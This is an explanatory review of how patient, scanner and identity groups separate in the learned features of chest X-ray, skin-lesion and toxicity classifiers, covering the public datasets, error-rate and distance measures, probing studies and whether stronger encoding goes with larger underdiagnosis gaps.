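# How patient, site and identity groups separate in learned features, and what this does to error rates

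## The datasets, their groups and the measures used

A trained classifier turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and bases its decision on that list. The representation often holds more information than the decision needs. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained chest X-ray models for a single task each, such as detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They then froze the trained models and fitted a simple statistical model to the representations. The simple model could predict the patient's sex from the effusion model's representations, although nobody had trained the effusion model to identify it. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2018) had reported a similar result for a model trained on 14 chest findings.

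If a model's learned features encode group membership, data from women and men may fall in different regions of the feature space, as may images from two scanners or comments about two religions. Researchers ask whether the model then makes more errors on one group than on another, and whether the separation causes those errors. Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets, whose labels and group records limit what studies using them can show.

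### X-rays and notes from one Boston hospital

MIMIC-CXR is a collection of chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, describe a processed release with 377,110 images from 227,827 imaging studies of about 65,000 patients, all of whom came through the hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2016. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, call the images intensive-care data. That does not match how Johnson and colleagues selected them, but there is some truth in it, because many of the patients were probably too ill to move easily. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, count 60.5% of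 the frontal images as portable, and staff mostly use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department.

The dataset's image labels come from two rule-based programs, NegBio and CheXpert, rather than from radiologists. (CheXpert is also the name of an X-ray collection from Stanford.) The programs searched radiologists' written reports for 14 categories and marked each as positive, negative or uncertain. One radiologist labelled 687 reports by hand to check the programs. The programs' F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, was 0.97 for mentions of effusion. Studies of underdiagnosis rely heavily on "No Finding", the label for a normal image. The programs scored only 0.53 on it, though the hand-labelled sample held just 30 such cases.

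Negation causes some of the errors. Rafferty and Rajan show a report whose conclusion rules out pneumonia but whose automatic label is pneumonia. Missing mentions are a larger problem, since roughly six in ten reports do not mention effusion. If these reports are counted as negative, 23% of the studies have effusion. If only clear positives and negatives are kept, as Kim and colleagues do, the figure is about 66%. Base rates from two papers on the same images may therefore not be comparable.

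A model's measured performance also depends on the source of the labels. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares several models on effusion in MIMIC-CXR, using AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models score 0.92 to 0.93 against labels for the images themselves and 0.82 to 0.84 against labels taken from sections of the reports. If report labels are less reliable for one group of patients than for another, part of any measured gap between the groups comes from the labels rather than the model.

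Kim and colleagues took each patient's race from MIMIC-IV, the hospital's electronic records, which share patient numbers with the X-rays. They used the patient's most frequent entry other than "unknown". In the version that Yang and colleagues used, 48% of the images show women; 61% come from White patients, 16% from Black patients, 3% from Asian patients and 20% from others. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) kept only scans from White, Black and Asian patients, 183,207 in all, so "non-White" covers different groups in different papers.

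The MIMIC notes are the free text in the same hospital's records, such as discharge summaries and nursing notes. The radiology reports behind the X-ray labels are also notes of this kind. Notes don't come with labels for prediction tasks, so researchers take the outcome from the structured part of the record, for instance from diagnosis codes. Kim and colleagues point out that the hospital assigns these codes at discharge, so a code can describe a condition that doctors confirmed only after the X-ray. The same problem applies to notes written early in the stay. Unlike images, notes often include the patient's age and sex in the first line.

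### Skin lesions and online comments

HAM10000, which Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler released in 2018, holds about 10,000 close-up images of pigmented skin lesions from several sources. Tissue examination confirmed the diagnosis for more than half of the lesions, and the other labels rest on follow-up, expert consensus or specialised microscopy. Studies of group differences usually merge the diagnoses into malignant and benign. The dataset records age, sex, body site and image source, but not race or skin tone. It is small by the standards of the field, and in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested their models on 1,000 of its images, 175 of them showing malignant lesions.

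Civil Comments holds 1.8 million comments from news sites. Paid raters judged whether each comment was toxic and which identities it mentioned, and each score is the share of raters who said yes. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, used a threshold of 0.5 for both kinds of score, which labelled 8% of the comments as toxic. In Surana's test set of 20,000 comments, 18,217 mention no identity group, while only 146 mention Black people and 83 mention Jewish people.

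In toxicity research, "group" can mean the people a comment mentions, the group its writer belongs to, or the group its rater belongs to, and studies often blur these meanings. For example, a Christian may write a comment about Muslims, and an atheist may rate it. In the studies by Alloula and colleagues and by Surana, the Civil Comments identity subgroups are all defined by whom a comment mentions. If a model wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims, the error affects everyone who writes about Muslims, whatever their own religion. When error rates differ between dialects, the groups being compared are groups of writers. Disagreement between raters affects the labels, and a model can learn it from them without making any errors as measured against those labels.

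### How often each group has the label

A subgroup's base rate is the share of it that truly has the label. The figures here come from Alloula and colleagues, with the group order corrected in two rows.

| Dataset and label | Subgroups | Base rates |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR: pleural effusion | Portable / fixed scanner | 35% / 11% |
| | Support devices present / absent | 39% / 17% |
| | Patient lying down / upright | 35% / 20% |
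| | Frontal / lateral view | 26% / 16% |
| | Over 60 / under 60 | 28% / 16% |
| | White / non-White (corrected) | 25% / 17% |
| | Men / women | 25% / 20% |
| | Other / private insurance | 24% / 19% |
| | English / other language | 22% / 22% |
| HAM10000: malignant lesion | Over 50 / under 50 | 27% / 8% |
| | Men / women (corrected) | 22% / 11% |
| | Trunk / extremities | 16% / 17% |
| Civil Comments: toxic | Race mentioned / not | 26% / 10% |
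| | Sexual orientation mentioned / not | 26% / 11% |
| | Gender mentioned / not | 15% / 10% |
| | Religion mentioned / not | 13% / 11% |

The corrections are needed because the published table almost certainly swaps the two group names for both race and language in the X-ray data. It attributes 66% of the data to non-White patients and 88% to people who do not speak English. Neither figure is plausible for this hospital, and Yang and colleagues count 61% of the same collection as White. The study by Glocker and colleagues also supports a swap for race, since it finds effusion in 27% of scans from both White and Asian patients but 16% of scans from Black patients. For language, the swap does not affect the rates because they are equal. The row for sex in HAM10000 also looks reversed. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker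 (2023) count 54% of the images as men's, the share that the published table gives to women, and they also find more malignant lesions among men.

The widest gap within the X-rays that does not involve age, race or sex is between portable and fixed scanners. Portable images contain more effusions, so a model could score fairly well by recognising the scanner and raising its estimate for every portable image, without using any information from the lungs. The difference in base rates also complicates comparisons of representations, because portable images as a group will lie closer to the effusion region even if the representation encodes nothing about the scanner itself. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the group therefore compare examples with the same true label.

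### Error rates and AUROC

The representation usually means the numbers in the layer just before a network's output. DenseNet-121, a network common in X-ray studies, has 1,024 of them. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The score is σ(w·z + b), where z is the representation, w is the weights, b is the constant and σ is the function that converts the sum. A decision threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no.

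Suppose a model examines 1,000 portable and 1,000 fixed-scanner images with the base rates above, and produces these invented counts at one shared threshold:

| | Effusion found | Effusion missed | False alarm | Correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable (350 with effusion) | 301 | 49 | 195 | 455 |
| Fixed scanner (110 with effusion) | 77 | 33 | 89 | 801 |

The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the model misses, which is 14% (49 of 350) for portable images and 30% (33 of 110) for fixed-scanner images. The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases that it flags, which is 30% (195 of 650) for portable images and 10% (89 of 890) for fixed-scanner images. The gaps are 16 and 20 percentage points, in opposite directions. Accuracy is 76% for portable images and 88% for fixed-scanner images, so the model appears to work better on fixed-scanner images even though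 it misses illness in them about twice as often. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share correct among the ill and the share correct among the healthy, is 78% for portable images and 80% for fixed-scanner images. It removes the effect of the base rate but still does not show which kind of error is more common in each group.

Underdiagnosis means that a model classifies an ill patient as healthy. For a disease label such as effusion, the false negative rate measures it. For the label "No Finding", the false positive rate does, since a false positive there is an ill patient classified as healthy. Yang and colleagues therefore compare false negative rates for diseases and false positive rates for "No Finding". A model satisfies equalised odds if both rates are equal across groups, and equal opportunity if just one of them is.

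AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. For example, if three ill patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible ill-healthy pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all five scores leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model then misses all three ill patients instead of one.

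Equal AUROC therefore does not guarantee equal error rates. Glocker and colleagues used one threshold for all patients in MIMIC-CXR, set to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. For effusion, the AUROC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.91 for Black patients. Yet the model missed 16% of effusions in White patients and 21% in Black patients, and its false positive rates were 22% and 15%, respectively. The model ranked patients about equally well in both groups, but the shared threshold was in effect stricter for Black patients.

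Toxicity research uses two variants of AUROC that compare comments across groups. BPSN AUC compares harmless comments about a subgroup with toxic comments that are not about it. A low value means that the harmless comments often score higher than the toxic ones. BNSP AUC compares toxic comments about the subgroup with harmless comments that are not about it. Surana treats a low BPSN AUC together with a high BNSP AUC as a sign that the model uses the identity term itself as evidence of toxicity.

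### Probes: can an attribute be predicted?

A probe tests what a representation encodes. Researchers freeze the trained model, remove its last layer and train a small new classifier to predict an attribute, such as sex, from the features that remain. They usually report the probe's AUROC on new examples. This score needs a baseline, because even an untrained network's features keep some information about the image. Glocker and colleagues therefore also ran their probe on a network with random weights and on one trained on everyday photographs.

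For a numerical attribute such as age, a probe's error needs to be compared with the error from guessing the mean and the error of a network trained to predict that attribute. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, probed an effusion model for age, with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the mean age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion model therefore encoded some age information, but far less than the images contain.

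A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Glocker and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes, and a small version of their example uses two numbers, x₁ and x₂. An object is orange when x₁ + x₂ is positive and blue otherwise, and it is a circle when x₁ − x₂ is positive and a cross otherwise. A colour classifier needs both numbers, so a probe on them can identify the shape perfectly, although shape plays no part in the colour decision. They compare a probe to a medical test that catches every case of a disease but has an unknown rate of false alarms. A failed probe only rules out information that this type of probe could detect, and a linear probe can miss an attribute that a more flexible classifier would find.

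Jones and colleagues measure subgroup separability from the images themselves, without a disease model. They train a full network on the raw images to tell two subgroups apart and use its AUROC as the measure, which ranges from 0.64 to 0.99 across their datasets. Latent separation is instead the distance between two subgroups in a particular model's representation, among examples with the same true label.

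Subgroup separability can be high while latent separation is low, but not the reverse. A model computes its representation from the image alone, so the representation cannot hold more information about a patient's sex than the image does, but the model can discard nearly all of that information. Alloula and colleagues demonstrate this with handwritten digits coloured red or green. The colour is plainly visible, so subgroup separability is as high as it can be. But in the representation of a network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, red and green digits lie hardly further apart than two random groups. Digits above five and digits below five lie about twice as far apart as the two colours, because the network has to distinguish between digits to classify them as odd or even. Alloula and colleagues hypothesise that latent separation predicts how much a group's performance depends on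 its share of the training data.

"Separation" has an unrelated meaning in fairness research, where it is another name for equalised odds. The "separation" of 0.02 that Brown and colleagues report describes how the true and false positive rates vary with age, not a distance between representations. A model can have high latent separation and still satisfy equalised odds.

### Distances: how far apart are the groups?

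The most common distance in this work is total variation distance, or TV. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event, and for histograms it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the bins:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

Suppose 100 women and 100 men all have effusion, and one number of the representation falls into four bins as follows:

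| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Men | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Difference in share | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 0.40, and the TV is half of that, 0.20. If women and men are equally common, someone guessing a patient's sex from that patient's value alone would be right at most 60% of the time, which is (1 + TV)/2.

TV does not depend on how far apart the bins are, so two groups that do not overlap have a TV of 1 whether they are next to each other or at opposite ends of the scale. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring how far, on average, one group's examples would have to move to match the other group's histogram. In the example it is 0.5 bin widths. The Fréchet distance treats both groups as bell curves and compares their centres and spreads. When each example is a single number, it is the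 squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Here it is 0.25, nearly all of it from the means. It does not detect differences in shape that leave the mean and spread unchanged.

A real representation has hundreds of numbers, and no dataset is large enough to fill a histogram in that many dimensions. Alloula and colleagues instead make a separate 50-bin histogram for each number, compute the TV for each and take the average, holding the true label fixed. This average can be much lower than the TV between the full representations, because it can miss differences in how the numbers combine. For example, if two numbers always have the same sign in one group and opposite signs in the other, each number's histogram may look identical for both groups, although the pair separates them completely. Yang and colleagues also measure distances between demographic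 groups, but they use another statistic and do not hold the label fixed, so their distances include differences in base rate.

Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. If we sort four patients from each of two identical populations into four bins, the first group may by chance fall 2, 1, 1, 0 and the second 0, 1, 1, 2, which gives a TV of 0.5 when the true value is zero. Chance differences don't cancel out because the formula takes their absolute values. With k evenly filled bins and n examples in each group, two samples from the same population have an expected TV of roughly √(k/(πn)). For 50 bins, this is 0.04 with 10,000 examples per group and about 0.5 with 60, the size of the smallest HAM10000 group.

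Alloula and colleagues found a TV above 0.25 for every way of dividing the HAM10000 test images, including a random division. The formula explains why even a random division gives a TV this high. A random half of their 175 malignant images contains about 88, and a random half of the 825 benign images contains about 412. With no real difference between the groups, the formula gives 0.43 for the malignant images and 0.20 for the benign ones, an average of 0.31. For their MIMIC-CXR test set of 26,590 images, the same calculation gives about 0.06.

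A TV of 0.3 would therefore be a sizeable separation in the X-rays but only noise in the skin images, so it is useful to compare each TV with that of a random split of the same size. Alloula and colleagues include such a split for every dataset and repeat their analysis with the Wasserstein and Fréchet distances. The Fréchet distance is also unreliable for small groups, because for 1,024 numbers it requires more than half a million variances and covariances, too many to estimate accurately from 60 images.

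## Demographic groups in medical images: what probing studies found

A disease model cannot encode more about a patient's age, sex or race than the image contains. The table shows the subgroup separability that Jones and colleagues measured for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. Each value is an average over ten networks trained from different random starting points.

| Images | Attribute | Subgroups | Separability (AUROC) |
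|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retina) | Sex | Men / women | 0.642 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | Sex | Men / women | 0.723 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | Age | Under 60 / 60 and over | 0.803 |
| PAPILA (retina) | Age | Under 60 / 60 and over | 0.812 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | Skin type | I–III / IV–VI | 0.891 |
| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | Age | Under 60 / 60 and over | 0.920 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | Age | Under 60 / 60 and over | 0.930 |
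| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | Race | White / non-White | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | Race | White / non-White | 0.951 |
| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | Sex | Men / women | 0.980 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | Sex | Men / women | 0.986 |

Skin types follow the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Chest X-rays reveal all three patient attributes well, but skin and retinal images reveal sex much less clearly.

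The low values are best read as lower bounds, because they depend on the amount of training data as well as on the images. PAPILA is the smallest of the five datasets, and its results for sex varied a good deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.057. Glocker and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks predicted sex accurately from retinal photographs, so 0.642 probably underestimates how much information about sex the retina contains.

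### Race in X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from X-rays, although radiologists generally cannot and many had assumed that the images did not contain this information. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from each of three large X-ray collections, including MIMIC-CXR, and tested each network on the other two. The AUROC on images from these unfamiliar hospitals ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

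They then looked for a simple explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, disease labels reached at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The image networks still scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on X-rays labelled "No Finding", so visible disease could not account for the result. However, a network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which fits less well with that conclusion. A smaller training set may explain some of the drop.

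Degrading the images did not isolate a cause either. Networks kept their performance on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not recognize them as X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as informative as the whole.

Gichoya and colleagues state that their work did not establish any new disparity in performance by race. They still write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They base that inference on their own result and earlier reports of unequal error rates, but they did not test whether the two are linked.

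How well a network can predict race depends on the kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on heart ultrasound videos. They predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their predictions of race were weaker and transferred poorly. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

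### What disease models keep

Glocker and colleagues tested how much information about race a network keeps from an image when it is trained to detect disease. They probed four versions of the same network on CheXpert, using each probe to try to separate one racial group from the other two.

| Training before the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 chest findings, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
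| 14 chest findings, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, yet its features predicted race as well as the disease models' features did. A probe score of 0.78 is therefore no evidence that disease training taught a network to recognise race. A network that Glocker and colleagues trained on disease, sex and race together predicted race with an AUROC about 0.17 higher. A simple probe could not recover most of the available racial information from the disease models' features.

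Glocker and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the features, which finds the directions along which they vary most. In the disease model, the direction that separated ill from healthy patients showed no visible pattern by sex or race, but younger patients clustered with the "No Finding" images. In the network trained on all three tasks, sex was the largest source of variation and disease the second largest. Visual checks can miss weak associations, and statistical tests found a small shift in the effusion scores of Black patients.

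Jones and colleagues compared the separability values above with probe scores from disease models. When they trained the models on the datasets' own labels, they found no significant association between the two, so attributes that were easier to read from the images were not reliably encoded more strongly. An association appeared only after they deliberately corrupted one group's labels. With eleven combinations, they could easily have missed a moderate association under the original labels.

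### Gaps that depend on the test set

Error rates can differ between groups because the patients differ, even if a model makes similar predictions for similar patients. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are on average about five years younger than White patients, and 38% of their scans are labeled "No Finding", compared with 29% for White patients. The false positive rate for "No Finding" is an average over the ill patients in a group. If those patients are younger or have milder disease, the model will mistake more of them for healthy.

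Glocker and colleagues tried to remove such differences by resampling the test set with replacement so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. They did not retrain the model. The rates below all measure underdiagnosis.

| Label and dataset | White: original / resampled | Black: original / resampled |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding, CheXpert (false positives) | 20% / 20% | 23% / 20% |
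| No Finding, MIMIC-CXR (false positives) | 19% / 20% | 25% / 21% |
| Effusion, CheXpert (false negatives) | 23% / 22% | 29% / 28% |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR (false negatives) | 16% / 15% | 21% / 20% |

For "No Finding", the gap vanished in CheXpert and fell from six percentage points to one in MIMIC-CXR. The effusion gaps did not change, and they mean different things in the two datasets. In the resampled MIMIC-CXR test set, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients (0.90 against 0.89), so the gap arose only because the shared threshold was stricter for Black patients. In CheXpert, the AUROC was lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87), so the model was also worse at ranking them.

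On the original MIMIC-CXR test set, the false positive rate for "No Finding" in Black patients was 25% whether the model was trained on MIMIC-CXR or on CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the composition of the test set causes much of the gap. But a bias shared by both training sets would produce the same result, and resampling cannot correct labels that are wrong more often for one group.

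### Foundation models and radiologists

Foundation models might keep more demographic information than disease models, since their features have to serve many tasks. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a proprietary model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, most of them from India. Its developers gave access only to the features, so the researchers trained new classifiers on the frozen model's features. They compared these classifiers with their own CheXpert disease model.

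The researchers took the three principal components most closely related to disease and, on each, compared men with women and each racial group with each of the others. Ten of these 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in the foundation model, against four in the disease model. The classifiers built on the foundation model also had larger performance gaps. The researchers measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For women, performance on "No Finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% below the model's average, and for Black patients, performance on effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% below it.

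The model with stronger encoding also had larger gaps, but only two models were compared. They also differed in their training data, and only the disease model had all its layers adapted to CheXpert. The foundation model performed worse for every group, so a poor fit to the task could have widened the gaps.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a foundation model and radiologists could identify patients' sex, age and race from chest X-rays. The model, CheXzero, learned by matching MIMIC-CXR images to their written reports, without disease labels. The test used 480 MIMIC-CXR images, with equal numbers from each age, sex and race group. A probe on CheXzero's features identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists, each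 with over ten years of experience in chest imaging, did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race.

The comparison favours the model because the probe was trained on labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. It shows what radiologists notice in their ordinary work but does not test what they could learn to see.

In a separate test on 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as radiologists or better, but its false negative rates differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did. Some of those groups contain few ill patients, so sampling noise affects these gaps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoded demographic information might drive the underdiagnosis, but their comparison with a conventional disease model complicates this explanation. On MIMIC-CXR, the two models had nearly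 the same AUROC for "No Finding" (0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the conventional model), and CheXzero had the smaller gaps. The conventional model generally had the smaller gaps on images from other hospitals.

### Do models that encode more have larger gaps?

Glocker and colleagues trained a network on disease, sex and race together. On MIMIC-CXR, its AUROC for effusion was the same as the ordinary disease model's in both White and Black patients, but its error rates at the shared threshold were different. It missed 14% of effusions in White patients and 26% in Black patients, a gap of 12 points, compared with five for the ordinary model. Its false positive rates were 23% in White patients and 11% in Black patients. The change was much smaller on CheXpert, and the result comes from a single trained network per dataset.

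Yang and colleagues tested the relationship on a much larger scale in a 2024 study, training 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. The models combined four labels, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. For each label and attribute, they compared the size of the underdiagnosis gap with how well a probe could predict the attribute. The gap was the difference in underdiagnosis rate between two chosen groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. For age, it reached 30 percentage points in some cases.

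| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race together | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These are five of the 16 combinations. In another experiment, with models trained on 14 labels at once, Yang and colleagues found positive correlations for every combination. The reported p-values imply that each correlation is based on only about 24 to 34 of the 3,456 models, so the evidence for each is weaker than the total suggests. That range would fit one training method run in 12 settings with three seeds each, minus the models that the researchers excluded for an AUROC below 0.7. Models that differ only in their random seed are also not fully independent observations.

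Yang and colleagues also studied eye and skin images. In 6,800 eye images, the false negative rate for retinal disease differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only three points between the sexes. In 32,259 skin images, the gaps by age and sex were below two points.

### Corrected models at new hospitals

If demographic shortcuts cause the gaps, training methods that discourage these shortcuts should narrow them. Yang and colleagues compared standard training with several such methods, including GroupDRO and DANN. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group on which the model currently does worst. DANN trains a second network to predict the group from the representation, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. With standard training, false negative rates for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between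 the youngest and oldest patients. Both methods could close this gap on MIMIC-CXR with a similar AUROC.

The correction made other measures worse. For "No Finding", models with smaller error-rate gaps tended to have larger gaps in calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies). The two gaps had a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Models with smaller error-rate gaps also had lower average precision and F1 scores.

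The smaller gaps also did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the MIMIC-CXR models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston also had a high AUROC elsewhere. The correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps at the other sites ranged from 0.98 (effusion, by age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung, by sex and race). It was below 0.5 in eight of the 16 combinations of finding and demographic grouping, so in those cases a small gap in Boston was weak evidence of a small gap elsewhere. In five of the eight it was negative, meaning that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

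A model that is fair on one dataset can be unfair on another because its performance worsens more for one group than for another. One model trained on CheXpert had almost the same false positive rate for "No Finding" in women and men. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women.

Yang and colleagues then asked which model a hospital should choose if it can only test on its own data. They compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest gaps on average. The comparison of rules is stronger evidence than the correlations because it tested each rule on new data. But its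 p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ exaggerates the certainty of the result. A rank test on 42 cases cannot produce a p-value that small, so it must come from the 1,000 random resamples of those cases. Race was also available in only one of the five external collections.

### Results that do not fit the pattern

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest counterexample in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. They froze Rad-DINO, a 12-layer chest X-ray foundation model, and trained small modules that combined features from four of its layers to detect eight findings in MIMIC-CXR. They then probed the modules for race, sex and X-ray view.

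Race was hardest to predict from layers 2 to 5, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, and easiest from layers 9 to 12, with 0.95. Yet Gupta and colleagues conclude that the early layers produced the largest performance gaps. Their detailed results show the largest variation for both the early layers and an evenly spaced set (layers 3, 6, 9 and 12), which predicted race with an AUROC of about 0.94. The performance gaps did not grow as race became easier to predict.

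They found no consistent relationship when they compared different kinds of module either. A small network on Rad-DINO's final summary features encoded race less than those features did (0.77 to 0.83, against 0.88 to 0.89). The module that combined several layers encoded race most and detected every finding best, but it reduced the gaps for some findings and increased them for others.

This result does not directly contradict the correlations of Yang and colleagues, because the two teams measured different gaps. Gupta and colleagues compared AUROC between groups, which cannot detect a threshold that is stricter for one group. By that measure, the network that had learned race alongside disease would have looked no worse than the ordinary model, despite its 12-point gap in missed effusions. Gupta and colleagues also balanced their test set, whereas the main analysis in the 2024 study by Yang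 and colleagues used the original mix of patients. In the Gupta experiment, even the early layers encoded race well, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model encodes almost nothing about race.

In a study of CheXpert, *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) found that the attributes easiest to recover from a disease model had the smallest performance gaps. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race, while the performance gaps were 1.6, 4.1 and 8.7 points, respectively. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises with the base rate even if a model ranks patients equally well in each group. In their data, 18.3% of Black patients had an enlarged heart, against 11.5% of White patients, while the rates for men and women were close. For race, they also reported the largest difference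 among three groups, which tends to exceed the difference between two. These choices of measurement may therefore explain part of the inverse order.

In *FairMedFM*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 20 foundation models on 17 medical image datasets, including MIMIC-CXR and HAM10000. On any one dataset, the models showed similar disparities between groups. If models with different features disadvantage the same group, the cause may lie in the patients, the images or the labels rather than in the features.

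### Skin images

Skin images reveal age and sex less clearly than X-rays do, but age is still a likely source of unequal performance. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) treats age as a confounder in HAM10000 because older patients have more melanomas and age also changes how skin looks.

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models on images from the ISIC archive, a large public collection of skin images, varying the shares of men and women or of five age groups. They tested every model on balanced sets. The sex gap partly followed the training data, since models did better on men when men formed the majority but about equally well on both sexes when women did. The youngest patients had the best results even when the training set consisted mostly of older people, so under-representation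 cannot explain the age gap. Older patients' lesions may be harder to classify. Raumanns and colleagues call the study exploratory and did no significance tests.

Skin tone is harder to study in HAM10000 because the dataset does not record it. Researchers have to estimate it from the images, and *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) warns that digital processing of the images' brightness and hue may have distorted the apparent skin tone. There are also few dark-skinned patients to compare. For *CAMEO* (2026), a melanoma detection study, researchers built an external test set of darker skin from the wider ISIC archive, but it contained only 100 images, half of them melanomas.

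The choice of skin-tone groups can affect the measured performance gap more than the choice of model. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) divided the same images first into three skin-tone groups and then into six. On HAM10000, the finer division increased the largest gap in F1 score by 33 to 42 percentage points for every model tested. On a second skin dataset, the increases across all measures were between 2 and 13 points. Some of the six HAM10000 groups were so small that a few mistakes could change their scores drastically, so the dataset cannot yet show whether models that encode skin tone more strongly perform worse on darker skin.

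### What a correlation across models can show

Within each correlation that Yang and colleagues report, all models are tested on the same label and the same images, so the mix of patients in the test set cannot by itself explain why one model has a larger gap than another. The models differ in training settings and random seeds, and the correlation shows that settings that lead to stronger encoding tend to lead to larger gaps. It does not show that removing the encoded information from a given model would shrink its gap.

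How much a model has learned could explain both how strongly it encodes age and how much its error rates differ between age groups. If a model assigns scores at random, its scores encode nothing about age, and it misses the same share of ill patients in every age group. As a model trains, it learns features that distinguish ages as well as diseases, and its error rates can start to differ between groups. Excluding models with an AUROC below 0.7 removes the worst ones, but the rest still vary considerably in quality.

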